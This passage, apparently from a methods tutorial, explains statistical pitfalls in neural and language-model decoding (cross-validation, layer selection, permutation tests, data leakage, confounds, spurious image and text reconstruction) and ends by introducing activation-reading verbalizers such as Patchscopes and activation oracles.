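The first term is large when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label $y_i$ of sentence $s_i$. The second term grows with the size of the weights. Fitting the quirks of a few examples tends to require large weights, so a higher $\alpha$ pushes the probe towards patterns that many examples share. If $\alpha$ is too high, the probe also misses real signal.

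Another option is to restrict the probe to a few directions in the activations. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), a probe restricted to three directions beat ordinary logistic regression with 200 or fewer examples but did worse with 500 or more.

Regularisation usually improves a decoder's performance on new data, but it doesn't make the training score trustworthy. It also makes weight maps even harder to interpret because, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out, the fit may give a large weight to one of two equally informative voxels and almost none to the other.

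### Nested cross-validation, step by step

To guard against overfitting, researchers test the decoder on examples it has not seen. With only 100 examples, they can't easily spare any for a permanent test set, so they use cross-validation. They divide the examples into groups called folds and test the decoder on each fold in turn, after training it on the others.

This is enough if they have fixed every setting in advance. Usually they also have to choose a penalty $\alpha$ and a layer or brain region, and if they choose whatever scores best on the test folds, they have used the test data for fitting. Nested cross-validation keeps the two apart:

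1. Divide the 100 examples into five outer folds of 20 and set one aside.
2. Divide the remaining 80 into four inner folds of 20. For each combination of layer and penalty, train on 60 examples, score on the other 20, and rotate until every inner fold has had its turn.
3. Choose the combination with the best average inner score and refit the decoder on all 80.
4. Score this decoder once on the 20 examples from step 1.
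5. Repeat with each of the other outer folds set aside, and average the five scores.

The chosen layer may differ across the five rounds, so the average estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of layer, rather than how well any one layer works.

Every step that learns from the data must use only the training data. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applies this rule even to rescaling the activations and reducing their number of dimensions, and *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) applies it to choosing electrodes. An alternative that takes less compute than nested cross-validation is to choose the layer by cross-validation on the training set and then test on entirely separate data, as in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026).

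These precautions matter more in some studies than in others. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, nested cross-validation lowered the score by at most 0.01. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which tested neural networks built for EEG, using the test data to choose the layer raised the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the final one only because it was chosen this way.

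### The best of 40 layers

Selection does the most damage when the test set is small. The earlier figure for a two-way test, a 4 percent chance of guessing at least 26 of 40 trials correctly, comes from the binomial distribution:

$$P(\text{at least } 26 \text{ correct}) = \sum_{k=26}^{40}\binom{40}{k}\,0.5^{40} \approx 0.040$$

The probability of getting at least 25 of 40 answers right by guessing is 0.077, so a decoder needs at least 26 correct answers, or 65 percent, to reach the usual threshold of $p < 0.05$.

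Now suppose the researcher tests a probe at each of 40 layers, and none of them contains the information. If the layers were independent, the chance that at least one reached 26 would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.040)^{40} \approx 0.81$$

A researcher who reports only the best layer would therefore claim a discovery about four times in five. To keep the overall risk below 5 percent, the best layer would need 30 correct answers, or 75 percent.

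The layers' results are correlated because each layer adds to the same residual stream. If all 40 layers gave identical answers, the risk of a false success in at least one would be only 4 percent. If they behaved like 10 independent layers, it would be about 34 percent. Correlation therefore lowers this risk, so the 30-answer threshold is stricter than necessary. But correlation also makes false successes more likely to appear in several consecutive layers, which can look convincing.

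Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) wanted to know how deep in a protein-structure model a probe can first detect where small molecules bind. A common rule is to look for three layers in a row above the chance threshold. In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, they tested this rule on artificial data with 65 stages, strongly correlated noise and a weak signal that started at stage 20. The rule placed the start at stage 1, but requiring five stages in a row gave the right answer.

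They also checked both rules on the real model with shuffled labels. The three-layer rule raised a false alarm in 12 to 17 percent of runs. If the layers had been independent, three false positives in a row, at 5 percent each, would have occurred in fewer than 1 percent of runs. The five-layer rule raised a false alarm in 4 to 7 percent of runs, close to the intended 5 percent.

### A permutation test that repeats the selection

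Nobody needs to know how strongly the layers are correlated to correct for the search. A permutation test measures what the search finds when there is nothing to find:

1. Run the full analysis and record the best accuracy over all layers, $M_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the labels, using the same shuffled order at every layer.
3. Refit the decoder at every layer, including any choice of penalty or features, and record the best accuracy again.
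4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say $B = 1{,}000$.
5. Count how often the shuffled data did at least as well as the real data:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : M_b \ge M_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

Using one order for all layers preserves the correlation between them. Shuffling each layer separately would produce 40 unrelated results and make the threshold for the maximum too strict. It would also break up the runs that caused errors under the three-layer rule. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) states the general principle that the shuffled analysis has to match the entire real one.

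Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, searched 1,089 places in Mistral-7B to test whether groups such as young Democrats and older Republicans are as far apart in the activations as in their survey answers. In a permutation test, which shuffled the groups, the 95th percentile of the best correlation among 1,024 places was 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the attributes. The best real correlation was 0.74, for age combined with party, so chance is a poor explanation for it. But when Robbani chose the location on part of the data and scored it on the rest, that correlation fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. The weakest result, for race combined with religion, fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32. The permutation test shows whether there is an effect, but held-out data give a fairer estimate of its size.

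### When training and test examples share a source

All of this assumes that test examples are really new, and in the 40-class EEG dataset mentioned earlier they were not. Six people saw 50 images of one class in a row, half a second each, then 50 of the next class. The researchers who collected the data trained a decoder on some images from each block, tested it on others, and reported 82.9 percent accuracy, where chance is 2.5 percent.

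In *Training on the test set?*, Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018) reran the released code and got 93.7 percent accuracy. They got about the same accuracy from one millisecond of EEG taken at a random moment while the image was on the screen, which suggested that the decoder did not depend on how the response to an image unfolds. Filtering out the slow components of the signal cut accuracy to about 32 percent. Accuracy fell to chance when they tested the decoder on a person outside the training data.

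That last result is weak evidence by itself, since brains differ. But nobody could have split one person's data properly, because each class appeared in only one block. Li and colleagues therefore recorded a new participant twice, once with blocks and once with the same images in rapid, mixed order. The earlier chance accuracy came from the mixed order. When they replaced the image classes with a meaningless label for each stretch of mixed images, accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent, as long as they kept the slow components.

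*Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020) defended the use of blocks, arguing that the rapid sequence weakened brain responses, partly because of its fixed timing, and that people process images differently when the classes are mixed. This is a reasonable objection to the chance result, but it does not explain why meaningless labels worked so well. *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (2020) also reports a test that avoids the objection by training on one block-design session and testing on another from the same person. Accuracy fell to chance when the second session presented the classes in a different order.

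An ordinary permutation test would not have caught this problem. Shuffling the labels image by image breaks the link between label and block, so the shuffled accuracy drops to chance and the real result looks highly significant. Shuffling the labels of whole blocks would have kept the link, and the shuffled decoder would have been about as accurate as the real one.

Sometimes the leak is small. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026) covers recordings of blood oxygen in the brain made with near-infrared light. In its data, splitting each person's trials into consecutive stretches, instead of at random, lowered average accuracy only from 59.9 to 58.6 percent. The size of the leak depends on the design, so researchers have to measure it for each dataset.

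A language model does not drift over a session, but its prompts are often closely related. Two paraphrases of one question, two prompts from one template, or two tokens from one conversation have similar activations. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe can give the test example the training example's label just because the two are similar.

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) describes a leak between training and test data in an earlier version of the same work. The probe had to tell which of two replies a person had preferred, using the difference between the activations for each. The dataset contained every difference twice, once with its sign reversed, and a random split often put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set. The probe scored 84.5 percent with that split, and 61.5 percent with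 both copies in the same set and some smaller corrections.

A second probe in Kirin's work labelled one reply at a time and scored 21.75 percent, far below chance. The replies came in pairs that followed the same conversation and had opposite labels, and often one reply was in the training set and the other in the test set. The probe had learned to associate the conversation with the training reply's label, which was wrong for the test reply. Kirin first took this score as evidence about how the model stores preferences. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports the same effect in another dataset of pairs.

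| What training and test data shared | Accuracy when shared | Accuracy when separate | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of images (Li and colleagues) | 93.7% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Neighbouring trials (*fNIRSAtlas*) | 59.9% | 58.6% | Varies by task |
| Sign-reversed copies (Kirin) | 84.5% | 61.5% | 50% |
| Conversations with opposite labels (Kirin) | 21.75% | 54.9% | 50% |
| Paired examples with opposite labels (*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*) | 24.4% | 56% | 50% |

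The remedy is to split the data by family, which requires identifying the families, and they may not be obvious. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), short or templated replies produced identical activation vectors, some of which ended up on both sides of the split. Many auditory attention datasets use the same stories for every listener, so new listeners do not guarantee new speech. In *CoupleFlow*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) compared the recordings' loudness curves to find repeats and kept all copies of a story together.

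The right family also depends on the claim. A decoder trained on one set of cat and dog photographs would probably work on new recordings of the same photographs, even if the activity came from the retina, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas note. To show that a region separates cats from dogs, the researcher has to test the decoder on photographs of other cats and dogs.

### Circular analysis

Leakage can also happen before anyone splits the data. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues warned against "double dipping", using the same data both to select what to analyse and to analyse it.

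For example, suppose a researcher has 100 samples with 5,000 features of pure noise, and keeps the 20 features that differ most between limes and tangerines. Across these samples, each of the 20 differs by about two thirds of a standard deviation, purely by chance. A linear decoder that combines them will be about 90 percent accurate even under cross-validation, because the researcher used the test folds to choose the features. If the researcher instead selects features using only the training set in each fold, accuracy falls to 50 percent.

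The same bias affects simpler comparisons. The MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, published a simulation in which a researcher picks a brain region because it responds more to condition A than to condition D, then compares A with condition B. The simulation had no true difference between A and B, but the comparison showed a significant one at $p < 0.01$. Choosing the region for a high response to A also selects voxels where noise raised that response. The false effect disappeared when the researcher used separate data to choose the region.

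Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake by browsing readouts, noticing that "orange" appears at one layer on certain prompts, and then reporting how often it appears at that layer on those prompts. They need to measure that frequency on new prompts.

### Confounds that decoders pick up

A decoder can also pass every test on new data by detecting a confound, a real signal that happens to correlate with the label. *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis* (Todd, Nystrom and Cohen, 2013) showed that decoding is vulnerable to some confounds that a conventional brain-imaging analysis removes.

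Suppose some people find limes harder to imagine than tangerines, and others find tangerines harder. A conventional analysis averages the lime-minus-tangerine difference over people, so the effects of difficulty cancel out. A decoder fitted to each person separately can use difficulty in either direction, so it might score 60 percent for everyone, and averaging those scores would not remove the effect. Probes fitted separately to several language models have the same weakness.

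*Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) gives a more recent example. In a dataset where people imagined saying whole words or single speech sounds, a decoder distinguished words from sounds with 84 percent accuracy. If one class contained more words than the other, a decoder could therefore succeed without detecting which words people imagined. When the researchers used only the seven speech sounds, an apparently significant imagined-speech effect disappeared.

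If a design can't avoid a confound, researchers often try to remove it afterwards. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) tested common methods by decoding gender from brain scans while controlling for brain size.

Dropping people until brain size no longer correlated with gender made accuracy too high, because it tended to remove the people who were hardest to classify. The alternative was regression, which estimates the effect $\hat{\beta}$ of the confound $C$ on each brain measurement and subtracts it:

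$$X' = X - C\hat{\beta}$$

Estimating $\hat{\beta}$ from all the data at once made accuracy too low, sometimes significantly below chance. Correcting the measurements with that estimate left them less related to gender than random data would be, so a weak pattern in the training folds tended to reverse in the test fold. The bias went away when Snoek and colleagues estimated $\hat{\beta}$ from the training folds only and used that estimate to correct both the training and test folds.

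Even then, this kind of regression removes only the linear effects of measured variables. It also removes real signal that overlaps with the confound. If nearly all the lime prompts are longer than the tangerine prompts, subtracting the effect of length also removes much of the effect of fruit. No calculation can separate the two, so the researcher needs some short lime prompts.

### From control tasks to text baselines

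In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a check on whether a probe is succeeding through its own capacity to learn. The researcher trains an identical probe on a control task with random labels and, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, subtracts its accuracy:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

In a control task for word labelling, each word gets one random label that it keeps in every sentence, so "lime" might always be class 3. A probe can succeed on new sentences only by memorising each word's class. If a flexible probe scores 95 percent on parts of speech and 90 percent on the random classes, its selectivity (the difference between the two scores) is only 5 points, and much of its success on parts of speech could come from memorising words.

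Researchers still use this measure. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) used it to compare linear and nonlinear probes at each layer. *Refit the Probe* (2026), whose labels change along a sequence, shuffled whole label sequences between inputs. Its control probes scored no better than the baseline, while most of its real probes were nearly perfect.

But a control with random labels does not show whether a probe has learned a template. If every fruit prompt starts with the same phrase, the real probe will score 100 percent and the control will score 50, so selectivity will be excellent even if the probe detects only the phrase. Much of the 2026 work therefore adds other comparisons.

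| Control | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Memorising, or an error in the analysis | Any real feature that goes with the label |
| Random directions in the activations | A difference so large that almost any direction shows it | A template that only the trained probe detects |
| The same network before training | A score that comes from the architecture | Surface features that only a trained network encodes |
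| A classifier that sees only the text | A label that wording or length gives away | Features the text classifier cannot learn |

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used random directions as a control, and they scored at chance in all six models. This is the weakest of the four controls because a probe that had learned a template would also pass it.

The text classifier is the most useful addition. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* trained classifiers on the words in each question and on simple properties such as its length, and counted only how far the probe outperformed the best of these baselines. *Excess Separability* (2026) combines random labels with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences.

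If a probe's score is its best over many layers, that selection inflates both the score and the probe's lead over a text classifier. A model's weights and input text also fully determine its activations, so a powerful enough text classifier could in principle match any probe. A lead therefore shows that the model has made the information easier to extract from its activations than it was for that particular classifier to extract from the text.

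### Linear or nonlinear decoders

The main argument for linear decoders came up earlier: a downstream neuron or layer could compute the same weighted sum. They also limit memorising.

Nonlinear decoders can be useful because a linear one can miss content completely. Suppose one feature of the activations is +1 when a question is about tense and −1 when it is about spelling, and another is +1 when a passage is in the past tense and −1 when it is in the present. The product of the two features shows whether they match, but a linear decoder, which applies a threshold to a weighted sum of them, can't classify all four combinations correctly.

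Kirin describes another limit. A linear probe that scores the difference between two replies computes

$$w \cdot (h_A - h_B) = w \cdot h_A - w \cdot h_B$$

which is one score for each reply, subtracted. Such a probe cannot show whether the model stores a comparison between replies or a separate value for each. Kirin therefore trained small nonlinear networks. One that scored each reply separately reached 64.9 percent, compared with 61.5 for the linear probe, although about one point of the gain came from first reducing the activations to fewer dimensions. A network that saw both replies together did only 0.7 points better still, with a confidence interval from 0 to 1.4, so the question remains open.

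In *Refit the Probe*, a nonlinear probe raised accuracy from 80 to 85 percent on one network but made little difference or did worse on others, so both linear and nonlinear probes are worth running. Ivanova and colleagues recommend choosing a decoder according to the goal. The decoder doesn't need to be restricted if the goal is to find out whether information is present at all, but it should resemble the next stage if the goal is to find out whether that stage could use the information. They also mention a third option, measuring how complicated a decoder has to be before it succeeds.

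When brain data is scarce, a linear decoder usually overfits less. Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking of methods changed between seen and imagined pictures, so performance on seen pictures is a poor guide to which method is best for imagery.

### What changes when data are plentiful

A language model can supply as many examples as a researcher can write prompts for. This almost removes sampling error, the part of the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited number of examples. For a decoder with true accuracy $p$ and $n$ independent test examples, the standard error is

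$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50 percent accuracy, the standard error of a decoder's measured accuracy is 7.9 percentage points with 40 test examples and 0.5 points with 10,000. With 10,000 examples, choosing the best of 40 layers does little harm, because chance inflates the best layer's accuracy by only about a point.

Bias doesn't shrink. If a probe would be right 60 percent of the time on its own, but a template gives away the answer in 30 percent of prompts, it scores

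$$0.3 \times 100\% + 0.7 \times 60\% = 72\%$$

with a hundred prompts or a million. More data only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number, and a tiny difference in length between fruit and vegetable prompts becomes highly significant.

Kirin's results include an earlier nonlinear evaluator that compared the two replies in each of 8,552 test pairs, always with the preferred reply first. It chose correctly 94.9 percent of the time. When Kirin put the preferred reply second, accuracy fell to 19.2 percent, because the evaluator had learned to favour whichever reply came first. Combining its scores from both orders gave an accuracy of 64.7 percent. The fixed order had therefore inflated accuracy by about 30 points, far more than the standard error of about half a point.

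Large datasets can also contain less independent evidence than they seem to. If each conversation provides $m$ tokens and the probe's errors on tokens from one conversation have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ tokens are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent examples. A hundred conversations of 500 tokens give 50,000 examples, but with $\rho = 0.1$ they are worth about 980.

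Templates and topics set a similar limit. If a researcher writes 10 templates and the probe's accuracy varies between them with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of its estimated accuracy on new templates is at least $10/\sqrt{10}$, or about 3 points, however many prompts each template generates. The best use of plentiful data is therefore to write more templates and reserve some of them, with their topics, for testing. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, varied the phrasing and characters of its short stories and left whole types of scenario out of training.

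## Checking that the output comes from the signal and not from the decoder's prior

A decoder that generates pictures or sentences needs a check that a classifier does not, because part of its output comes from its prior. It can draw a convincing lime, with a shine on the peel and a shadow on the table, from brain activity that carries little more than "fruit", and a viewer can't tell from the picture alone which parts came from the brain.

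### A realistic picture of the wrong thing

Most image decoders have two stages. A translator, usually a linear regression, turns voxel values into features, a list of numbers describing an image. A generator then turns the features into a picture. Many recent decoders use features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Their generator is a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by the features. If the features carry only "giraffe, outdoors", the diffusion model still produces a sharp picture of a giraffe.

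Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, tested two decoders of this kind on pictures people were looking at. On the Natural Scenes Dataset, which the decoders' developers had used, both captured what the test images showed, and one also captured most of their layout. On Deeprecon, a dataset designed to keep the object categories in the test images out of the training images, the output still looked realistic but resembled the targets much less. Even when the person had seen a simple geometric shape, the decoders produced a realistic image that looked quite different.

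An older method, introduced in *Deep image reconstruction from human brain activity* (Shen, Horikawa and colleagues, 2019), worked on both datasets. It repeatedly adjusts a picture until the picture's features match those decoded from the brain. Two of that paper's four authors, Kei Majima and Yukiyasu Kamitani, also worked on the 2024 study, so they were comparing newer methods with their own.

NSD has around 30,000 brain samples per person, but when Shirakawa and colleagues mapped the CLIP features of its images, they found only about 40 clusters. A single word, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis", could describe each one. The test images fell into the same clusters, and many closely resembled a training image, with the same kind of object in a similar layout. A translator could therefore do well on NSD by recognising the cluster and letting the generator fill in the rest.

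Two further tests suggest that it did. In one, the team compared the decoded features with those of the correct test image and all 8,859 training images. With CLIP features, the correct image was almost never the best match. This test is hard because the training set contains near-duplicates of the test images, but the features used by the older method still picked out the correct image at a moderate rate. In the other test, the team removed a whole cluster, such as skiing, from the training data. The decoded features for skiing pictures then fell into other clusters. For many clusters, the decoder never identified the right one when it had been left out of training, although guessing would succeed 2.5 percent of the time.

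### Output dimension collapse

The formula for ridge regression, the usual translator, helps to explain this. Let each row of $X$ be the brain activity for one training image, and the same row of $Y$ that image's features. For new activity $x$, the predicted features are

$$\hat{y} = Y^{\top}m = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, y_i, \qquad m = X\left(X^{\top}X + \lambda I\right)^{-1}x$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty on large weights. The brain activity affects only the coefficients $m_i$. Whatever the person sees, the prediction is a weighted sum of the features of the training images.

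Suppose there are three features: green, orange and blue. Every training image is either a lime, with features (1, 0, 0), or a tangerine, with features (0, 1, 0). Now the person looks at a blue teapot. The prediction might be (0.6, 0.3, 0) or (0.2, 0.7, 0), but the third number is zero for every possible pattern of brain activity. The generator receives a mixture of lime and tangerine features, so it draws fruit.

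Real training images differ in many more ways. Zhang and colleagues point out that weighted sums are strictly confined to part of the feature space only when there are fewer training images than feature dimensions. With more images, the limit is less strict, but the penalty still shrinks the prediction towards the directions in which the training features vary most. If the features form clusters, these are mainly the directions that separate the clusters. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. They argue that it can also occur in nonlinear translators, perhaps more severely, because they fit the training data more closely.

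Fixing the problem would take more varied training pictures, not more pictures of giraffes. In simulations with a fixed, large number of training examples, the translator never identified a new cluster after training on only a few clusters, but did so reliably after training on enough of them. The number it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions. This is fairly encouraging, because the training images have to cover each way in which pictures can differ, but not every combination of those differences, which would take exponentially more clusters.

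Another remedy is to predict each feature from its own subset of voxels. *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (2025) considers the case where each feature depends on only $s$ of $d$ voxels. An ideal method then needs on the order of $s\log(d/s)$ training examples. With 20 relevant voxels out of 5,000, that is about 110, ignoring constant factors. This works only if the brain represents the chosen features that sparsely.

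The generator can fail even when the features it receives are correct. To test this, Shirakawa and colleagues gave each generator the true features of the target image instead of features decoded from brain activity. The older method returned close copies of the image, but the two newer methods returned pictures with the right meaning and a different appearance. With those two methods, even perfect decoding of the brain would not have recovered what the person saw.

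### The best of five pictures from shuffled brain data

One of the two decoders generated five pictures for each test image, and its developers kept the one most similar to the target. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this procedure after shuffling each voxel's values separately across the test images, which destroyed any relation between the brain activity and the images. They still obtained convincing examples.

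A rough calculation shows why this is less surprising than it sounds. Suppose that with shuffled input each picture lands at random in one of 40 equally common clusters. The chance that at least one of five lands in the right cluster is

$$1 - \left(\frac{39}{40}\right)^5 \approx 0.12$$

About 12 of 100 test images would get a picture of the right kind of thing, which is enough for a figure in a paper. The other decoder's developers did not select pictures this way, and in a later report they showed three out of five, chosen at random.

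Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, express the general problem as a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{convincing} \mid \text{the picture reflects the brain activity})}{P(\text{convincing} \mid \text{it does not})}$$

If "convincing" means realistic, the illustrative probabilities given for a convincing picture are 0.95 when the decoder worked and 0.90 when it didn't. The ratio is 1.06, so a realistic picture is almost no evidence that the decoder worked. If "convincing" means that the true image can be identified from the picture among 100 candidates, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.01, and the ratio is 90. A better generator makes both genuine and spurious pictures more realistic, so the ratio for realism stays near 1.

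### What an identification score can hide

Identification is a better test than realism, but the result depends on which wrong answers are included. In the common pairwise version, the scorer checks whether the reconstruction is more similar to the true image or to one other test image, the distractor.

Suppose the test set has $k$ equally large categories, and the decoder recovers the category but nothing else about the image. In a large test set, a randomly chosen distractor comes from the same category as the target with probability $1/k$. The decoder can then only guess, and is right half the time. Otherwise the distractor comes from a different category, and the decoder is right with some probability $q$. Adding the two cases gives the formula Shirakawa and colleagues use:

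$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{k}\cdot 0.5 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)q$$

If the decoder always gets the category right, $q = 1$. Even if it cannot distinguish one lime from another, it scores 0.25 + 0.5 = 75 percent with two categories, 0.05 + 0.9 = 95 percent with ten, and almost 99 percent with NSD's 40 clusters.

A decoder can score above chance in pairwise comparisons even when it gets the category wrong. In the test that removed whole clusters from the training data, pairwise accuracy was often above chance although the decoder almost never identified the right cluster. If it decoded a skiing picture as surfing, for example, the output would still be closer to skiing than to a giraffe. The easiest improvement is to take distractors from the target's own category, so that a decoder that recovers only the category scores at chance, or 50 percent.

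The similarity measure matters as much as the distractors, as a dispute over imagined pictures shows. Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima (2024) reported reconstructing natural images, such as animals and objects, that people had only imagined. They reused recordings from Shen and colleagues, in which three people recalled pictures they had memorised, and extended an older method with CLIP features and a random sampling step. In figures compiled by Zhang and colleagues, pairwise identification of imagined natural images rose from 50.4 percent with the older method to 75.6 percent with the new one. But Koide-Majima and colleagues scored each method by the similarity measure it was built to maximise.

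The Koide-Majima team defends this choice in its *FAQ (English)*, which gives nearly the same figures, 50.3 and 75.3 percent. The team presents the rule as the fair way to compare methods because each is scored with the measure it is based on. The rule treats the methods alike but puts their scores on different scales. The team decided against human ratings because the results depend on who does the rating.

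Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*, reran the published code. Their criticisms bear on both selection and scoring:

- The main figures showed only one of the three participants, and the reanalysis could not consistently match the quality of the published examples.
- Pictures made from decoded CLIP features alone looked quite unlike their targets. They still scored about 75 percent when CLIP measured the similarity, but close to 50 percent by pixel correlation.
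- Removing the CLIP features, the sampling step or both made little difference when the team scored every version with the same independent measures.

The third result most weakens the claim that the method improved, because it compares the old and new versions on the same scale. The second is easier to overinterpret. If the decoded CLIP features were unrelated to the target, pictures made to match them would score about 50 percent even when measured with CLIP. So 75 percent suggests that the brain activity carried some information about the imagined object, probably its general kind, but it does not show that the picture looks like what the person imagined.

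Neither side is neutral. Majima co-wrote the disputed paper and Kamitani the reanalysis, and both had helped develop the older method used as the baseline. Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that the reanalysis came from their own group. An outside team could do much to settle the dispute by scoring both methods with one independent measure and fixing the number of pictures per trial in advance.

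### Sentences from noise

Text decoders have the same weakness, and evaluating them with "teacher forcing" makes it much worse. A language model writes one word at a time, each based on the words before it. Under teacher forcing, the evaluator supplies the correct preceding words at every step, whatever the decoder wrote. After "She was born in New", a language model can guess "York" without any brain data. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) notes that several well-known EEG-to-text systems depend on teacher forcing in their evaluations.

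Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, trained EEG-to-text models on either EEG or random numbers, then tested each on both. The scores were similar in every combination. Teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding words as it predicts each new one, at least tripled the scores. Without it, the models often began their sentences with "He was", whatever the person had been reading. In *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (2026), an earlier type of model tested without teacher forcing got exactly the same scores on real EEG and on noise.

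Another useful comparison is with a language model that receives no brain data. *EEGHyena2* (2026) describes a test in which Llama-2, an older model from Meta, received the same opening words and length limit as an EEG decoder but no EEG. The EEG decoder scored 1.6 points higher on a measure that rewards words in the right order, but Llama-2 scored higher on several measures of overlapping phrases and similar meaning. After the opening words, both systems recovered less than 3 percent of the meaningful words in the true text. Common scores for generated text can therefore look good even when almost nothing has come from the brain.

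Some text decoders pass such tests. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) notes that the fMRI story decoder of Tang and colleagues fell to chance when researchers replaced its brain-based scores with random ones. *Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) tests a system that decodes a few "anchors" for the meaning from EEG and then has a language model write the sentence. It reports that the decoded anchors led to much better sentences than random anchors. This shows that the sentence depends on the anchors, but it is weaker evidence that the anchors depend on the EEG, because a decoder that ignored the EEG and always chose the most common anchors might also beat random ones.

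If a decoder's score stays the same on noise, the decoder is not using the signal. A collapse in the score is harder to interpret, because the decoder may just perform badly on input unlike anything in its training. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* calls such a collapse weak evidence that the decoder reads neural content. *Escaping the BLEU Trap* treats its new model's gibberish output on noise as a point in the model's favour, but a fragile model would also produce gibberish. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) reduces the problem by matching the noise to the mean and variance of the real recordings, and also runs the language model alone.

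### Null-signal controls

The most natural-looking null signal is real brain activity from a different trial. The researcher trains the decoder as usual, gives it this activity, and scores the output against the original trial's target. The activity has all the usual properties of a brain recording but doesn't correspond to that target.

What the control tests depends on which wrong trial the researcher uses. Replacing the activity from a lime trial with activity from any other item, such as a hammer, tests whether the decoder uses the signal at all, while replacing it with activity from a tangerine trial tests whether the decoder recovers anything more specific than "fruit".

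A related control changes the distractors. In a test of MIRAGE, a decoder for imagined pictures, people chose between a reconstruction from real brain activity and one that the same system had made from random activity. Because the same generator produced both pictures, people could not identify the right one by its realism. As in the comparison with any other item, a decoder that recovered only the category could still pass.

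Zhang and colleagues combine these ideas in a measure they call neural dependence:

$$\Lambda = E_{\text{real}} - E_{\text{null}}, \qquad \tilde{\Lambda} = \frac{E_{\text{real}} - E_{\text{null}}}{E_{\text{real}} - E_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $E_{\text{real}}$ is the average score with the right activity, $E_{\text{null}}$ is the average with mismatched activity, and $E_{\text{chance}}$ is the score from guessing. $\Lambda$ is the drop in the score, and $\tilde{\Lambda}$ is that drop as a share of the score above chance. The generator should use the same random seeds for both runs.

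The decoder that recovers only the category scores 95 percent on ten categories. It scores 50 percent on average when given activity from a randomly chosen trial, but still scores 95 percent when given activity from another item in the same category, because it produces the same kind of picture.

| Null signal | Real score | Null score | $\Lambda$ | $\tilde{\Lambda}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any other item | 95% | 50% | 45 points | 1 |
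| Another item in the same category | 95% | 95% | 0 points | 0 |

The same decoder therefore depends on the brain signal completely or not at all, according to which null the researcher reports. Both are needed.

Neural dependence is a proposed measure, and Zhang and colleagues stress that nobody has validated it on independent data. It also cannot distinguish imagined content from other signals that correlate with the label. If a decoder relies on eye movements or the brain's response to the written cue, mismatching the trials removes that information too, so $\Lambda$ will still be high. The measure adds little for a classifier that outputs one of a few labels, because mismatched trials bring the score down to chance almost by construction. A permutation test on new data is more useful for such a classifier.

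Such controls are still uncommon. In a preliminary check of ten imagery studies, Zhang and colleagues found that one fully reported a suitable null control and five partly reported one. Newer work may be improving. *AVID* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of scenes imagined from spoken descriptions, includes both shuffled fMRI and matched noise among its checks. Each decoder tested there generates several candidate pictures and selects among them by its own rules, so a null run has to repeat that selection, just as a permutation test has to repeat the choice of layer.

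### How verbalizers turn activations into words

A verbalizer combines the two stages of an image decoder in one language model. Researchers use four verbalizer designs to read the activations of the model under study, called the subject.

Patchscopes needs no training when the verbalizer is a copy of the subject. The researcher runs the subject on a text and saves the activation at one token, usually the last. The researcher then runs the verbalizer on a separate prompt, such as "The name of the city is", replaces one of the verbalizer's activations with the saved one, and lets it continue the sentence.

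Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. The verbalizer receives a question and the activations of every token in the subject's text, which are taken from one layer and inserted at the verbalizer's first layer.

**Activation oracles** are also language models trained to answer questions about activations. Each oracle is a copy of the subject model with a small set of added trained weights. Its prompt contains one placeholder for each token of the subject's text, and the researcher inserts the activations there. The researcher can then ask any question, such as which word the subject is hiding.

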